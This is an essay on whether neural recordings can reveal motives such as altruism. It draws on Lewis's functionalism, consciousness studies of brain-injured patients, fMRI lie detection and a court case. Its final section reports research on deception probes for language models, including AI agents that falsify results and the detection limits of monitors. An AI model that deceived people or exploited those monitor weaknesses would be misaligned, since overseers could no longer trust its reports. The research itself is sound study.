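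Beth's case is far-fetched, but there are more ordinary reasons to doubt the third premise. Nathan and Del Pinal point out that under functionalism, once scientists know a neural state that can fill a mental state's role, finding it is evidence that the person has the mental state. They add that scientists seldom know what fills the role. Most reverse inferences rely on something weaker, which Nathan and Del Pinal call an *associative law*. Such a law says that a brain pattern and a mental process occur together reliably enough for a researcher to infer one from the other, whether or not they are identical. This makes reverse inference compatible with functionalism, but it doesn't avoid the correlation argument, since researchers normally establish these associations from cases in which they already know the mental process.

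### Finding the state that fits the role

The philosopher David Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, proposed a way to identify mental states with neural ones that doesn't start from known cases. It provides the strongest reply to the correlation argument. His reasoning, applied to Ana, is:

altruistic desire = whatever occupies causal role R (by definition)

neural state N = what occupies causal role R (by neuroscience)

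so altruistic desire = neural state N

Lewis compares this to a detective's speech in a country house. The detective announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. He says, among other things, that Y set a time bomb in the attic and that X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room. At first his listeners know X, Y and Z only from his story. If they then learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did all these things, and that no other three people did, they have to conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard, and no one needs a collection of solved murders to learn what conspirators look like first.

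For mental states, common sense provides the story. Lewis suggests collecting the platitudes that everyone knows about how mental states relate to one another, to what people perceive and to what they do. The words for mental states then become blanks to fill in. A small part of the story about Ana might say that there are states x and y such that:

- news of the stranger's illness tends to strengthen x;
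- evidence that the fund will pay for his treatment tends to produce y;
- x and y together tend to make Ana give;
- x stops making her give once she learns that he is well;
- x persists even if she stops believing that his recovery will benefit her.

If exactly one pair of states in Ana's brain does all this, x is her ultimate desire for his recovery and y is her belief that the gift will help. A full version would have blanks for every other mental state too, including the belief about benefit in the last line.

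The story doesn't have to be right in every detail. If the detective puts Y in the attic at 11:17 when it was really 11:37, his listeners can still work out who Y is. Likewise, Lewis asks only that the neural states fit most of the platitudes. This matters because common sense is often wrong about why people do things. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers didn't realise that the position of the stockings had influenced them, though their mistake doesn't cast doubt on the general principle that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want. But if nearly all the platitudes were false, nothing would fit them, and there would be no beliefs or desires to find.

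If Lewis is right, premise 3 of the correlation argument is false as a claim about what is possible in principle. A researcher could identify motives by checking which brain states do what common sense says motives do, without learning the rule from known cases. She wouldn't need known cases to test her answer either, because the test is whether a state fits that role. But she would need to know what each state causes, and neuroscientists today know far too little about that to use the method on anyone's generosity.

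This account also removes the need to choose between functionalism and type identity. A role defines the desire, but the desire *is* the neural state that fills the role, at least within a species or a single person. Detecting that state could therefore reveal a desire that a particular person's behaviour does not. *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (Lewis 1983) gives the example of a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C, in which a certain hardware state stores the number 6099241494 in register 17. If a defect in one machine stops this state from having its usual effects, the state still stores that number, because that is what it does in 58Cs generally. Similarly, someone in the state that is a desire for fame in people generally could desire fame even if his own behaviour gave no reason to think so.

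*Reverse inference and mind brain identity* (2015) suggests a possible reply, which is that behaviour still helps determine which brain states count as which mental states. The paper rejects two defences of mind–brain identity and says that a third may succeed, but only by giving behaviour that role. The two positions are compatible, because a brain reading could reveal a desire that nothing Ana does or says reveals, even if the brain state counts as a desire only because of what it typically does in people like her.

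### Cutting the link to Ana's own benefit

Lewis doesn't discuss altruism in these papers, but his method suggests a way to test whether Ana's desire for the recovery is ultimate, which is to see if it survives when she no longer believes she will gain from it. In a living person, researchers can only try to change such beliefs by varying the situation, as Batson did. With a complete record and enough knowledge of how brains work, a researcher could simulate Ana's brain, remove one belief at a time, and see what the simulated Ana does.

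If Ana had only one motive, the results would be:

| Belief removed | Ana ultimately wants the recovery | She ultimately wants pleasure from the recovery | She ultimately wants admiration |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recovery will please her | Still gives | Stops | Still gives |
| People will admire her for giving | Still gives | Still gives | Stops |
| The gift will help the stranger | Stops | Stops | Still gives |

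Someone who gives only to keep a promise would still give in all three cases, so the researcher would have to remove the giver's belief that she had promised.

If Ana has two motives, removing one belief at a time may not reveal them. Suppose she wants both the recovery and the admiration, and either desire would be enough to make her give. She will still give if she loses only the belief that people will admire her or only the belief that the gift will help, so each belief looks irrelevant when tested alone. She stops giving only when both are removed. Testing every combination of three beliefs takes 2³ = 8 runs. The researcher could start each run from the same brain state, so the simulated Ana would not remember the earlier tests or suspect what they were for. This solves two problems with real experiments, where each volunteer usually faces only one situation and her motives may change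 between tests.

The researcher must also distinguish a desire that stops at once from one that fades. If Ana stops wanting the recovery as soon as she no longer believes it will please her, she probably wanted it for the pleasure. If she instead goes on giving for a year, gets no pleasure from it and gradually loses interest, her concern for strangers may still have been an ultimate desire, because a desire can need occasional pleasure to survive without being a desire for pleasure.

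Nobody can yet simulate a human brain in this way, and a wiring map alone would leave out much of what the simulation needs. But if such a simulation were possible, the researcher could learn why Ana gave without seeing her do anything or asking her a question. The researcher could check the simulation's accuracy by comparing its predictions with real brain activity, which would not require knowing anyone's motive. Asking the simulated Ana why she gave would be no more reliable than asking the real Ana, because an accurate simulation would reproduce any self-deception.

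So the researcher would not need to observe behaviour as evidence, but it would still be part of the definition, because she would be working out what Ana would do if her beliefs changed. The researcher would also rely on a common-sense theory of desire that people have developed by living with and listening to others.

### When more than one interpretation fits

The simulation assumes that the researcher can pick out the states that are Ana's beliefs and desires. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, asked how far physical facts could determine this. He imagined someone who knows everything about a man called Karl as a physical system and has to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. This interpreter knows that Karl's fingers move along certain paths, but can't assume that he is signing a cheque, because that depends partly on his beliefs and desires. Lewis wanted to know what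 makes one interpretation correct, not to offer a practical method for finding it.

His answer consists of six principles, four of which mainly concern language. Under the *rationalization principle*, the interpreter should attribute to Karl beliefs and desires that give him good reasons for what he does. Under the *principle of charity*, these should be, as far as possible, the beliefs and desires the interpreter thinks Karl ought to have, allowing for his evidence and upbringing.

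The case of Ana and Beth shows why rationalization is not enough. Let p be the probability that the gift leads to the recovery, and c its cost. If Ana values the recovery itself at V, then for her:

value of giving = p × V − c

If Beth values the pleasure at L, and q is her confidence that the recovery will bring it, then for her:

value of giving = p × q × L − c

With p = 0.8, c = £50 and V = £100, giving is worth £30 to Ana. Giving is also worth £30 to Beth if she is certain of the pleasure and values it at £100, or if she is 50% confident of it and values it at £200. An interpreter can infer the £100 from their choices, but can't tell whether it is V or q × L.

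The principle of charity favours reading Ana as an altruist. If she has no reason to think that the recovery of someone she will never hear about again would please her, an interpreter should hesitate to attribute that belief to her. She is more reasonable if she simply wants him to recover. But a charitable interpreter is also supposed to attribute desires like her own, so a researcher who is convinced that everyone, herself included, ultimately wants pleasure might find it more charitable to interpret Ana as a hedonist. And if Beth really existed, an interpreter who relied on charity without also checking how Beth's beliefs and desires depended on one another might mistake her for an altruist.

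Lewis accepted that some questions about what a person wants may have no definite answer. If no interpretation fits all the principles perfectly, several compromises may be equally good, as perhaps with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. The same could be true of Ana if her concern for the stranger and her pleasure in helping are so entangled that no single account of what she ultimately wants fits best. The complete record would then not settle the question, even though nothing was missing from it.

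Lewis refused to accept that two different interpretations of a person's beliefs and desires could both fit *perfectly*. If someone proved that the known principles allowed this, he would conclude that people had not yet found all the principles. He acknowledged that this was a statement of faith. A draft paper, *Of Mice and Madmen*, argues that his way of defining mental states leads to far worse indeterminacy, so that anyone could count as having any consistent set of beliefs and desires. The paper attributes this to his reliance on what is typical in a population, and does not treat the problem as a reason to reject functionalism.

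That reliance also means that a record of Ana's brain alone may not be enough to determine her motive. In the *Postscripts*, the correct interpretation of Karl follows from the best overall scheme for his kind, and it isn't always obvious what his kind is. If the best scheme for humans in general and the best scheme for people with Ana's unusual wiring assigned her different motives, her motive would be indeterminate to that extent.

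### Whether scientists discover what a state is about

An altruistic desire has to be about someone else's well-being. Philosophers use *content* to mean what a mental state is about. Suppose activity in a group of Ana's neurons rises and falls with her chances of helping the stranger recover. The same activity may also track whether his bill is paid and whether she will soon be able to stop worrying about him. The brain state is altruistic if it is a desire for his recovery, but self-interested if it is a desire to stop worrying.

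The philosopher Frances Egan argues that neuroscientists assign content to brain states for their own purposes rather than discovering it there. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, sets out her argument to answer it. Take a pattern of activity in the fusiform gyrus, a region involved in recognising faces. A scientist could say that the pattern represents a face, a face-like shape, or two dots above a curved line, because it tends to occur with all of them. On Egan's view, the explanation consists of the mathematical function that the neurons compute, how they compute it, and which features of the environment their activity normally occurs with. The scientist chooses the word "face" only as a *gloss* on this explanation, to help readers see why the research matters.

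Egan sets two conditions that a neural state's content, or what it represents, must meet before it can explain anything. Scientists must classify neural states partly by their content, so that a change in content would change the system. A natural relation between the state and the world, rather than the scientist's interests, must also determine the content. She thinks content in neuroscience meets neither condition. The same neurons could compute the same function in an environment where their activity correlated with something else, without any change in the neurons.

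Heemskerk accepts both conditions but argues that a 2017 study of face recognition by Chang and Tsao meets them. In his view, a system's states can represent only what the system itself can distinguish and decode. A scientist can't decide that a state represents a difference between two things if the rest of the brain can't use that state to tell them apart. A change in a state's content would also affect how well the system recognised faces or force it to recognise them in another way.

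If Egan is right about motives as well as faces, a complete record of Ana's brain would explain every movement of her hand, but the word "altruistic" would partly reflect the researcher's interests. Heemskerk's approach suggests asking what counts as success for Ana's own brain. In a simulation, the researcher could have the bill paid while the stranger stayed ill, or offer Ana a pill that would make her forget him while he still needed help. If the state kept pushing her towards helping after the bill was paid, paying the bill was not its object. If it led her to refuse the pill, relief from worry was probably not its object either. These tests concern how Ana's brain works, so the researcher's interests would not decide the answer.

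The comparison with faces is limited because a scientist can show a monkey or a person thousands of faces and see how the neurons respond, whereas a desire often concerns something that hasn't happened and may never happen. Heemskerk defends the role of content in one well-studied case and doesn't claim that it plays the same role throughout neuroscience. Whether content plays that role in ultimate desires is an open question.

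### Whether a desire's origin matters

A record of the present brain could also leave out where Ana's concern came from. Piccinini and Schulz (2018), in *The Ways of Altruism*, argue that the traditional definition of altruism is too simple because it considers only what people want, not how their desires arise. They classify a desire by its content and also by what natural selection favoured in the mechanism that produced it:

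| How the desire to help arose | What the mechanism evolved to do | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Egoistically | Increase only the individual's own reproductive success | Ana's parents rewarded her for helping, and she came to want to help |
| Altruistically | Increase others' reproductive success, at least in part | A baby's cry triggers an innate urge to soothe it |
| Neutrally | Neither, as with a by-product | Someone helps a neighbour so often that she comes to want to |

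*The Evolution of Psychological Altruism* (2018) counts a desire to help as altruistic in content whether the mechanism behind it is egoistic or altruistic. It calls psychological altruism "classical" when the desire arises at least partly for the recipient's sake, and "nonclassical" when it arises for the helper's. The paper argues that evolution should favour the classical kind when the same desire to help is useful generation after generation, and the nonclassical kind when individuals can learn whom they benefit from helping.

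A scan of Ana's brain might contain traces of her childhood, such as memories of praise, but it would not show why her ancestors' brains evolved as they did. Suppose a machine assembled an exact copy of her. The copy would want the stranger to recover and would give in all the same situations. But natural selection would not have shaped the mechanism behind the copy's desire, so by Piccinini and Schulz's classification that desire would presumably be neutral in origin, while Ana's might not be. To tell the two desires apart, a researcher would need to know their histories, which Lewis included among the physical facts about Karl.

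On the standard definition, however, both Ana and her copy have an altruistic motive, because both give out of an ultimate desire for the stranger's well-being. Knowing where a desire came from can help us explain why someone has it, and perhaps predict when it will fail, but being praised as a child would not make Ana's present motive selfish.

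## When a brain reading replaces or contradicts a person's word

Philosophers have argued for decades about what to believe when a brain reading conflicts with what a person sincerely says. Doctors have used brain readings to look for awareness in patients who can't speak or act, and a defendant in the United States has asked a court to accept one as evidence that he was telling the truth. In all these cases someone wants to rely on a reading that the person's behaviour doesn't support, and the correlation argument seems to rule that out.

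### A device that contradicts Ana

In 1958 the philosopher Herbert Feigl imagined an *autocerebroscope*, a device that would show a person her own brain activity while she attended to her thoughts and feelings. Suppose Ana watches one as she gives her 50 pounds. The device classifies her motive as self-interested, but she sincerely says that she only wants the stranger to recover.

In 1962, Kurt Baier held that someone can lie about being in pain, but that it makes no sense to suppose she is sincerely mistaken about it. On his view, a brain-reading device is reliable only if its readings match what truthful people report, so if a reading conflicts with what someone says, either she is lying or the device is wrong.

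David Armstrong took the opposite view in 1963, arguing that introspective knowledge is not incorrigible. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he meant that a person could be mistaken in a sincere report of her own mental state. Being in a state is distinct from being aware of it, so either might occur without the other. If neuroscientists had a well-supported theory of which brain states go with which experiences, they could have good reason to think that a sincere person was wrong.

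Baier's argument is much stronger for pain than for motives. It is hard to say what the difference would be between being in pain and sincerely feeling that one is. But when Ana denies that she gave to be admired, she is making a claim about what caused her to act, and Nisbett and Wilson showed that people often get such claims wrong. So she could be mistaken even if Baier is right about pain. That doesn't mean the device is right, because Armstrong's argument requires a well-supported theory, and nobody has one for motives.

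The psychologist Morten Overgaard defends a more recent version of Baier's position. He argues that researchers need people's reports to learn what a pattern of brain activity means, so brain readings can't override reports. Pauen (2023), in *Mental measurement and the introspective privilege*, replies that a method can depend on reports in general without every report being correct. His example is Anton's syndrome, a rare disorder in which blind people insist they can see. They describe a doctor's tie when he isn't wearing one, or a window in a room without windows. Their visual cortex is also severely damaged. Scientists know that such damage causes blindness partly because other patients have reported losing their sight, and they use that knowledge to reject these patients' claims that they can see.

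Scientists may also accept the person's word over other evidence. Soldiers with severe wounds sometimes say they feel no pain, and Pauen thinks there are strong reasons to believe them, because under stress the spinal cord can block pain signals before they reach the brain. In both examples, scientists accept the account that best explains all the evidence, and they can explain how the misleading evidence arose. To accept the device's reading over Ana's word, a researcher would similarly want evidence from her behaviour and an explanation of why she would sincerely deny her motive.

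### The record that would justify siding with the device

The device's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether it is right when it contradicts someone. Consider again the 100 donors of whom 50 gave out of concern and say so, 35 gave for their own benefit and say so, and 15 gave for their own benefit but sincerely report concern. Ana is one of the 65 who report concern, and 50 of those 65, or 77%, are right. Suppose the device is equally accurate for altruistic and self-deceived donors:

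| Accuracy of the device | Altruistic donors it contradicts | Self-deceived donors it contradicts | Chance that it is right when it contradicts a donor who reports concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 15 | 10.5 | 41% |
| 77% | 11.5 | 11.5 | 50% |
| 90% | 5 | 13.5 | 73% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 14.9 | 97% |

The researcher should believe the device over Ana only if it is more accurate than people who say what she says. If the device were right 70% of the time, its reading would raise the chance that she is self-deceived from 23% to 41%. That is some evidence against her, but the device would still be wrong in most of these disagreements.

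The device may not read both kinds of donor equally well. Suppose it is right about 90% of the altruists and 90% of the donors who admit to a selfish motive, but only about three of the 15 who deceive themselves, perhaps because researchers trained it on self-reports. It would be right about roughly 80 of the 100 donors, but it would contradict eight of those who report concern and be wrong about five of those eight.

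So the researcher needs a record of past disagreements. She could look at earlier donors who reported concern but whose scans the device classified as self-interested, and check what they did when they could give in secret or when somebody else had already paid. If most of them lost interest when giving was secret, she would have reason to trust the device over Ana's report. If most still gave in secret and stopped only when the money was no longer needed, she should believe Ana. Researchers could therefore use the device to correct Ana's testimony only after checking it against other people's behaviour.

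Pauen describes an experiment in which researchers could compare a measurement with reports more directly. If a person's left eye sees a red pattern moving left and her right eye sees a green one moving right, she sees one pattern at a time and switches between them. Her eyes tend to follow the pattern she is seeing. The researchers showed the same pattern to both eyes and changed it themselves, so they knew when each switch occurred. Eye movements marked the switches more accurately than people's reports did. To do the same for motives, a researcher would have to switch Ana from concern to self-interest and know that the switch had worked.

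Feigl's device would also create a practical problem, because Ana can see the screen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) notes that people can learn about their own minds from readouts of brain activity, much as they learn about other people's, whereas introspection is supposed to be a way of learning about one's own mind that nobody else can use. If Ana looks at the screen and then admits that she may have wanted admiration, she might have noticed something about herself or simply believed the device. Researchers who want to use her testimony to check the reading should ask for it before they show her the screen.

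### Patients who can respond only in a scanner

In 2006, Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned a 23-year-old woman who had been in a vegetative state for five months after a severe brain injury. She appeared to be awake but unaware. According to *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury*, they asked her to imagine playing tennis and then to imagine walking through her home. Her brain responded differently to the two tasks, and each response resembled that of healthy volunteers. The researchers concluded that she was aware and following their instructions.

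In 2010, Martin Monti and colleagues reported a larger study of 54 patients. Five could change their brain activity on request in this way, including two in whom doctors could find no voluntary behaviour at the bedside. The researchers then asked one of these five patients six questions about his life, such as whether his father had a particular name, and told him to imagine one activity for "yes" and the other for "no". He answered five correctly. The sixth question produced almost no activity in the relevant regions.

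Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, collected data on 353 adults at six centres in several countries. Each had at least one test with fMRI or with electrodes on the scalp (EEG). The tests included imagining tennis and imagining opening and closing a hand:

| Patients | Number tested | Followed a command on fMRI or EEG |
|---|---|---|
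| Did not follow spoken commands at the bedside | 241 | 60 (25%) |
| Followed commands at the bedside | 112 | 43 (38%) |

About half of the 60 patients had already shown some sign of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes, though they hadn't responded to commands. Many of the others seemed to be unconscious, so the scans did detect mental activity that doctors at the bedside had missed. Because the 25% includes both groups, it doesn't mean that one in four apparently unconscious patients is aware. The study's patients also weren't a random sample, and the proportion varied from 2% to 45% between centres.

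The second row of the table shows that a negative result means little. More than 60% of patients who could follow a command at the bedside didn't appear to follow one in the scanner or on EEG. Bodien and colleagues suggest that the tests require more memory and concentration than a simple bedside request, and note that the centres had designed their analyses to avoid false positives, even if that meant missing some patients. fMRI and EEG agreed hardly more often than chance would predict, perhaps because patients' awareness fluctuates or because the two methods measure different things.

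Researchers could not validate their methods against the patients' own behaviour, because the patients showed no outward sign of following commands. Before testing patients, the centres therefore tried the methods on healthy volunteers, who could understand the instructions and confirm that they had followed them. Each study tested five to 16 volunteers and detected a response in 70% to 100% of them. Patients' later behaviour provides a further check, since those who follow commands in the scanner tend to recover faster and to be doing better a year after their injury.

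These studies are the best evidence that a scan can reveal a mental state in someone whose behaviour reveals nothing, but the patients were still responding to instructions. When someone imagines tennis because a doctor asked her to, the change in her brain activity serves the same purpose as a raised hand. The researchers chose the instruction, so they knew what a correct response would look like and when it should start and stop. Bodien and colleagues argue that a chance match is unlikely because a patient has to keep up the task for minutes.

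No instruction could produce an altruistic motive in the same way. People can imagine tennis at will, but they can't want something for its own sake because a researcher tells them to. If the researcher told Ana to give out of concern and she gave, her motive might be to please the researcher. He could ask her to imagine the stranger recovering, but then the scan would show only her brain activity while she imagines a recovery, which someone indifferent to the stranger could also imagine.

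He could ask Ana a question, as Monti and colleagues asked their patient. If she could not move, she could imagine playing tennis to answer that she had given out of concern. This would still be testimony, given through a scanner instead of by voice, and if she had deceived herself about her motive, she would imagine tennis just as sincerely. Monti and colleagues could check their patient's answers against facts about his family, but there is no record of Ana's motive to check her answer against.

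### A lie detector that also tracks selfish choices

Lie detection looks easier than reading motives, because a researcher can know whether a statement is false, but it is still hard to build a detector that responds to lying and not to something that usually accompanies it. Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, tested for this problem by having people play two games that differed only in whether they could lie.

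In both games, the volunteer saw two ways of dividing money, such as $10 for herself and $7 for another player, or the reverse. The other player would choose between them without seeing the amounts, with only the volunteer's message to guide him. In the deception game, she told him which option would earn him more, and could get the larger sum for herself by lying. In the control game, she told him which option she preferred him to choose, so she could get the larger sum by making a selfish request.

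The researchers scanned 40 people and analysed 33, leaving out seven who made nearly the same choice every time in at least one game. Volunteers sent the selfish message in 54.6% of the rounds where it was a lie and 61.9% of the rounds where it was not, so some seem to have been reluctant to lie. The people who lied most were not reliably the ones who made the most selfish requests.

The researchers trained a classifier on 32 people playing the deception game and tested it on the remaining person, repeating this until they had tested everyone. They tested it in two ways. In one, it received two average scans from the same person, one of her lies and one of her honest messages, and had to say which was which. In the other, it scored individual rounds, and the researchers calculated how often a lie would score higher than an honest message:

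| Test | Lies against honest messages | Selfish against generous requests |
|---|---|---|
| Two average scans from one person | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Individual rounds | 56.6% | 55.4% |

Chance accuracy is 50% throughout. The classifier was trained only on the deception game, yet it did almost as well in a game where nobody could lie. The difference between 78.8% and 69.7% is three people out of 33, and neither difference in the table was statistically significant. The classifier did no better than chance at distinguishing lies from selfish requests.

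Liars and selfish requesters shared more than an aim, so the classifier may have detected something other than selfishness. They may all have been weighing the two sums, guessing how the other player would react, or feeling uneasy about breaking a social norm. Lee and colleagues mention all of these as possible explanations. The labels also came from choices, so the classifier learned what brain activity goes with taking the larger share, which people can do for different reasons.

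Lee and colleagues then tried to remove the shared signal. The classifier gives each voxel a weight, and b stands for the whole list of weights. Let C be a second list, which records how strongly each voxel's activity goes with selfish choices in the control game. The researchers subtracted a multiple of C from b:

corrected weights = b − k × (C·b / C·C) × C

Here C·b means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the results, and the researchers adjust k until the classifier performs at chance on the control game. Suppose there are two voxels, with b = (3, 1) and C = (1, 1), so selfishness raises both equally. Then C·b = 4 and C·C = 2, and if k is 1 the corrected weights are (3, 1) − 2 × (1, 1) = (1, −1). The new score is the first voxel minus the second, so selfishness cancels out, but anything that raises the first voxel more than the second still raises the score.

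After this correction, the classifier no longer tracked selfish requests but could still distinguish lies from honest messages in individual rounds, at 56.0%. It could also distinguish lies from selfish requests, though only at 53.3%. This is evidence that something in the brain differs between lying and being openly selfish, but it is far too weak to use on a single statement. The classifier may also have been detecting the effort of thinking about whether a message was true, rather than deception itself, because only the deception game contained messages that could be true or false.

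Anyone who builds such a detector, for people or for AI models, can test it on a similar control task. A researcher with a motive classifier like Hein and colleagues' could require it to perform at chance on rounds in which the volunteers kept the money. This would make the classifier less likely to rely on memories of the partner. But it removes only the confounds that the control task contains, and the researcher has to think of them first.

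Neuroscience News' *Brain Activity Reveals When White Lies Are Selfish* describes a 2021 experiment in which Kim and Kim tried to read the motive behind a lie. Participants told lies that earned a reward for themselves, for a stranger, or for both. A lie that benefits both is ambiguous in the same way as Ana's gift. In people with more selfish motivation, activity in part of the prefrontal cortex during these lies resembled activity during purely selfish ones. But the experiment used lies told for a stranger as its standard for altruism, and someone might tell such a lie to feel good about helping rather than out of concern for the stranger.

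### What a court required

Lorne Semrau, a psychologist, ran two companies that provided psychiatric care in nursing homes. Prosecutors accused him of billing public insurers for more expensive services than his doctors had recorded. He said he had acted in good faith, and in 2009 his lawyer had him tested by Steven Laken, the head of a company that sold fMRI lie detection. The trial court refused to admit the results, and a jury convicted him of three counts of fraud. In *United States v. Lorne Semrau* (Stranch, 2012), a federal appeals court upheld both the exclusion and the conviction. It was the first American appeals court to decide whether fMRI lie detection evidence was admissible in a criminal case.

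The prosecution had to prove that Semrau intended to defraud, so the dispute was close to one about motives. Laken scanned him twice, asking about different charges each time. The first result was "not deceptive" and the second was "deceptive". Laken thought tiredness might have affected the second result, so he repeated that test on another day with shorter questions. The result of the repeat test was "not deceptive".

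The law required the judge to consider whether people had tested the method, whether other experts had reviewed it, how often it made errors, and whether scientists in the field accepted it. The method had passed some laboratory tests and peer review. But in those tests, people had pretended to steal a ring or a watch and risked losing a small payment, whereas Semrau was facing prison for things he had done years earlier. Nobody knew the error rate in a situation like his. Laken's studies had also included only people aged 18 to 50, and Semrau was 63.

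Repeating the test was another problem, because it gives a liar more chances to pass. Suppose a liar has a 10% chance of a "not deceptive" result on each test, independently of the others. If he can take up to three tests and stop when he passes, his chance of passing is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Laken had said that the test often classified truthful people as liars, and the judges worried that this could justify retesting anyone until he passed. Prosecutors didn't know about the tests in advance, so Semrau would have lost nothing by failing. The results also applied only to his answers as a whole, so even Laken agreed that Semrau might have lied when answering some of the most important questions.

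The judges doubted that anyone could ever measure the method's accuracy outside the laboratory, since only Semrau knew whether he was lying. Researchers who study motives are in a worse position, because Ana may not know her own motive. Laken accepted that the scan could show at most whether Semrau believed his answers when he gave them, not what he had been thinking when he sent the bills. *fMRI and Lie Detection* similarly notes that someone who sincerely misremembers an event may show no sign of deception. So if Ana has convinced herself that she gave out of concern, even a perfect lie detector would classify her as truthful.

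Day on Torts' *Use of Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* quotes a passage in which the court accepted that a trial judge might one day admit fMRI lie detection or some technology that nobody has yet imagined.

### Validating a reading on other people

A brain reading can require no behaviour from the person being scanned, even if it was validated using other people's behaviour. The woman who imagined tennis did nothing observable, but healthy volunteers had shown what imagining tennis looks like in a scanner. If researchers had a validated test for altruistic motives, they could likewise apply it to Ana without asking her anything or watching what she did. According to premise 4 of the correlation argument, researchers can know motives only through behaviour and testimony. This is plausible for the people used to validate a test, but it need not be true of everyone scanned later.

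This independence extends further when the new person resembles the people in the validation studies. The patients, unlike the volunteers, had injured brains, which may be one reason the tests missed so many patients who could follow commands. Ana might differ from earlier volunteers in her age, culture, or the way she thinks about charity, and a pattern that accompanies self-interest in them might accompany something else in her. Testing the classifier on more people like the earlier volunteers would not reveal this. If researchers had trained it on students, for example, they would have to test it on older donors whose motives they had established in some other way.

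## Reading beliefs and deception from inside a language model

Brain scans are blurred and incomplete, so someone might still blame the correlation problem on the instruments. Researchers can check this with language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. With a copy of a model, they can record every number it computes while it writes a reply, without noise, and run it again from exactly the same state. Jonas and Kording had similar access to their chip, but engineers had designed the chip and could explain how it worked. A language model instead gets its inner workings from training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well. Researchers then have to find out what those numbers do.

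A model breaks text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer turns each token into a list of numbers, its *activations*, which the next layer uses as input. A researcher who asks a model whether Paris is in France can print out thousands of activations for every token at every layer, but none is labelled "true" or "lying". So premise 1 of the correlation argument, that a neural record contains no label for a motive, also holds for a perfect recording of an artificial network.

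Most of this research concerns deception rather than altruism, but it faces similar difficulties. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. To detect it, a researcher has to know what the model believes and is trying to achieve, just as she would have to know what Ana believes and wants.

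### How to build a probe

A *probe* is a classifier applied to the internal activity of an artificial neural network. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, like the classifier for the 60 donors.

To build a probe that detects deception, a researcher first collects examples. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes a probe whose developers told a model to be either honest or deceptive, then asked it where cities are. "Deceptive" here means little more than that the model was told to deceive. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a stricter label for replies from the Liars' Bench dataset. It counts a reply as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and got something wrong that it otherwise gets right. This excludes ordinary mistakes, but it doesn't show that the model was trying to make anyone believe anything.

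Next, the researcher records the activations at one layer. Suppose there are only two per reply, and that they average (1, 4) for honest replies and (3, 3) for deceptive ones. The direction from the first average to the second is (2, −1), which gives:

score = 2 × first activation − 1 × second activation

The average deceptive reply scores 3 and the average honest one scores −2. Real probes use thousands of activations, and researchers usually fit the weights by logistic regression, a standard statistical method. Either way, the probe can use any difference between the two sets of replies. If every deceptive example followed an instruction to lie, the probe may detect the instruction rather than the deception.

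She then sets a threshold. Halfway between the averages would be 0.5, but a monitor that checks millions of replies needs a stricter one to avoid producing more false alarms than people can review. A stricter threshold also misses more real cases. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. The probe's AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, was 0.979, close to the maximum of 1. With a threshold that set off false alarms on 2% of harmless turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. With a 1% false alarm rate, it caught 18.9%. Even that lower rate would produce 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless turns.

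The agents in that test ran on Google's Gemini, but the researchers replayed the transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied the probe to GLM's activations. GLM had not falsified anything, so the probe can't have detected an intention inside Gemini, only signs of falsification in the transcripts that GLM's activations reflected. This may be very useful for catching falsification, but it is closer to observing behaviour than to reading a mind.

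Finally, the researcher tests the probe on new cases, ideally involving a different kind of lie. The score still measures agreement with the labels, so it won't reveal systematic label errors.

### Looking for beliefs without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to identify a model's beliefs without using any labels. If they had fully succeeded, premise 3, that a researcher must learn her rule from known cases, would be false for a model's beliefs. They relied on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true, and thought few other features in a model would have this structure. Their approach resembles Lewis's proposal to look for whatever state fits a role, except that their description of the role is very short.

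Their method, contrast-consistent search, starts with yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" The researchers turned each question into two texts, one answering "Yes" and the other "No", and recorded the model's activations for both. They subtracted the average for all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and did the same for "No", so that the probe could not just detect the last word. The probe then gave each text a probability of being true, p₊ for "Yes" and p₋ for "No", and they adjusted it to make this quantity as small as possible:

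loss = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term penalises a probe for assigning 0.5 to everything, which would also make the first term zero. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Across ten datasets and five models, the method answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The method's accuracy on UnifiedQA went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so in this case the model's internal activity was a better guide to the truth than its answers.

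The method still used labels in one step, because it sorts answers into two groups without showing which group is "true". Burns and colleagues chose the assignment that gave the higher accuracy, which required knowing the right answers. They described a way to avoid this in principle.

A more serious problem is that almost anything can pass their test. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved this in a few lines. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter z, and let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Now consider a probe that sets p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h:

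loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0 + 0 = 0

A probe that detects the letter z gets a perfect score, even though it has nothing to do with what is true.

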